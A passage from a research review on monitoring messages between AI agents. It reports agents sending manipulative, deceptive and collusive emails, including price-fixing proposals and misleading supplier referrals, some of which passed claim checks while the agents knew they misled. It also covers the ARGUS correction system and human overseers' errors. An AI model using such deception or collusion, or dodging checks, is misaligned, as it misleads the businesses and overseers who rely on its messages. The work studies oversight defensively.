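Agents kept 57% of the promises to transfer money or products that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32% of those in neutral ones. The researchers conclude that the senders could follow through on what they wrote. This result counts against the idea that the misaligned emails were just confused talk, but it is only weak evidence about whether the senders' false statements were deliberate.

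### Misleading emails that passed

Another 69 emails passed both the text check and the records check, but the sending agent's reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. That is about one for every five emails those two checks flagged. The number is uncertain, since Gemini found 91 such emails and GPT-5.6 Terra found 131, but all three models found a substantial group.

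An email can mislead without containing a false statement. One of the codebook's examples of manipulation is sending a competitor to an expensive supplier while keeping a cheaper one secret. The supplier's name and prices could all be correct. To catch this, an overseer would have to know about the cheaper supplier or see the sender's reasoning.

Collusion can also pass a claim check simply because a proposal to collude need not contain a false claim. In one email, an agent proposed that the businesses align their prices at $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water. The stage that read the whole email caught this, which suggests keeping such a stage even when the claim check works well.

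An overseer can also use signs from outside the message. After receiving a misaligned email from a competitor, an agent had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Agents that were low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, though this link was weaker under the other two models. Low stock was associated with more manipulation but not with more false claims. This finding is based on few cases, but if it holds, an agent under pressure may become more manipulative in ways that a claim check can't detect.

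### Correcting messages instead of returning them

*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) describes ARGUS, a system that checks messages more loosely. A corrective agent reads messages sentence by sentence, looks for statements that conflict with its existing knowledge, and adds a persuasive correction. It keeps no record of confirmed claims and consults no outside evidence.

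ARGUS monitors only some of the connections between agents, starting with those that link the most agents. After each round, it estimates what false conclusion an attacker is aiming for and moves to the connections whose messages come closest to that conclusion.

The researchers tested ARGUS on 108 tasks in which they fed misinformation to the agents. Averaged over four models, the teams completed 71% of the tasks without ARGUS and 78% with it. A language model also scored, from 0 to 10, how far the final answers supported the false conclusion. ARGUS lowered this score from 4.7 to 3.4, still well above the 1.3 that teams scored when nobody attacked them.

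A lack of knowledge explains little of what remained. When the researchers told the corrective agent the truth about each false claim, the score fell only from 3.4 to 3.2. When they stopped it from moving between connections, the score rose to 4.3. Reading the right messages therefore mattered more than knowing the facts, at least on questions that a model's general knowledge can help answer. This may not hold for questions about a company's own records, where general knowledge doesn't help.

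These results aren't directly comparable with the filter's, because the tasks, attacks and scores differ. But both studies found that asking agents to check themselves gives little protection. In the ARGUS tests, self-checking raised the share of completed tasks by only one or two percentage points.

### Human overseers

Software did the checking in all of these experiments. No known study has tested whether people catch more misleading messages between agents when they read a list of extracted claims. Tools that extract claims for readers exist for other purposes. *Attribution Gradients* (2025), for example, describes one that splits AI-written research summaries into claims and shows evidence for and against each.

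The closest evidence comes from people checking AI answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who had only the source document with people who also saw either relevant passages from it or an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made people faster, but those who saw the explanations trusted the answers more and became worse at noticing wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise between speed and accuracy on simple checks. A display for human overseers should perhaps show each claim beside the log entry it depends on, without a paragraph arguing for the verdict.

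People may also overrule a checker that is right. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who saw a model's verdicts before judging whether statements were deceptive were right only 76% of the time, although the model was right 90% of the time. Both studies asked people about texts from a single source. Nobody yet knows how well people would judge a steady stream of flagged claims from a team of agents, where most of the flags may be false alarms.
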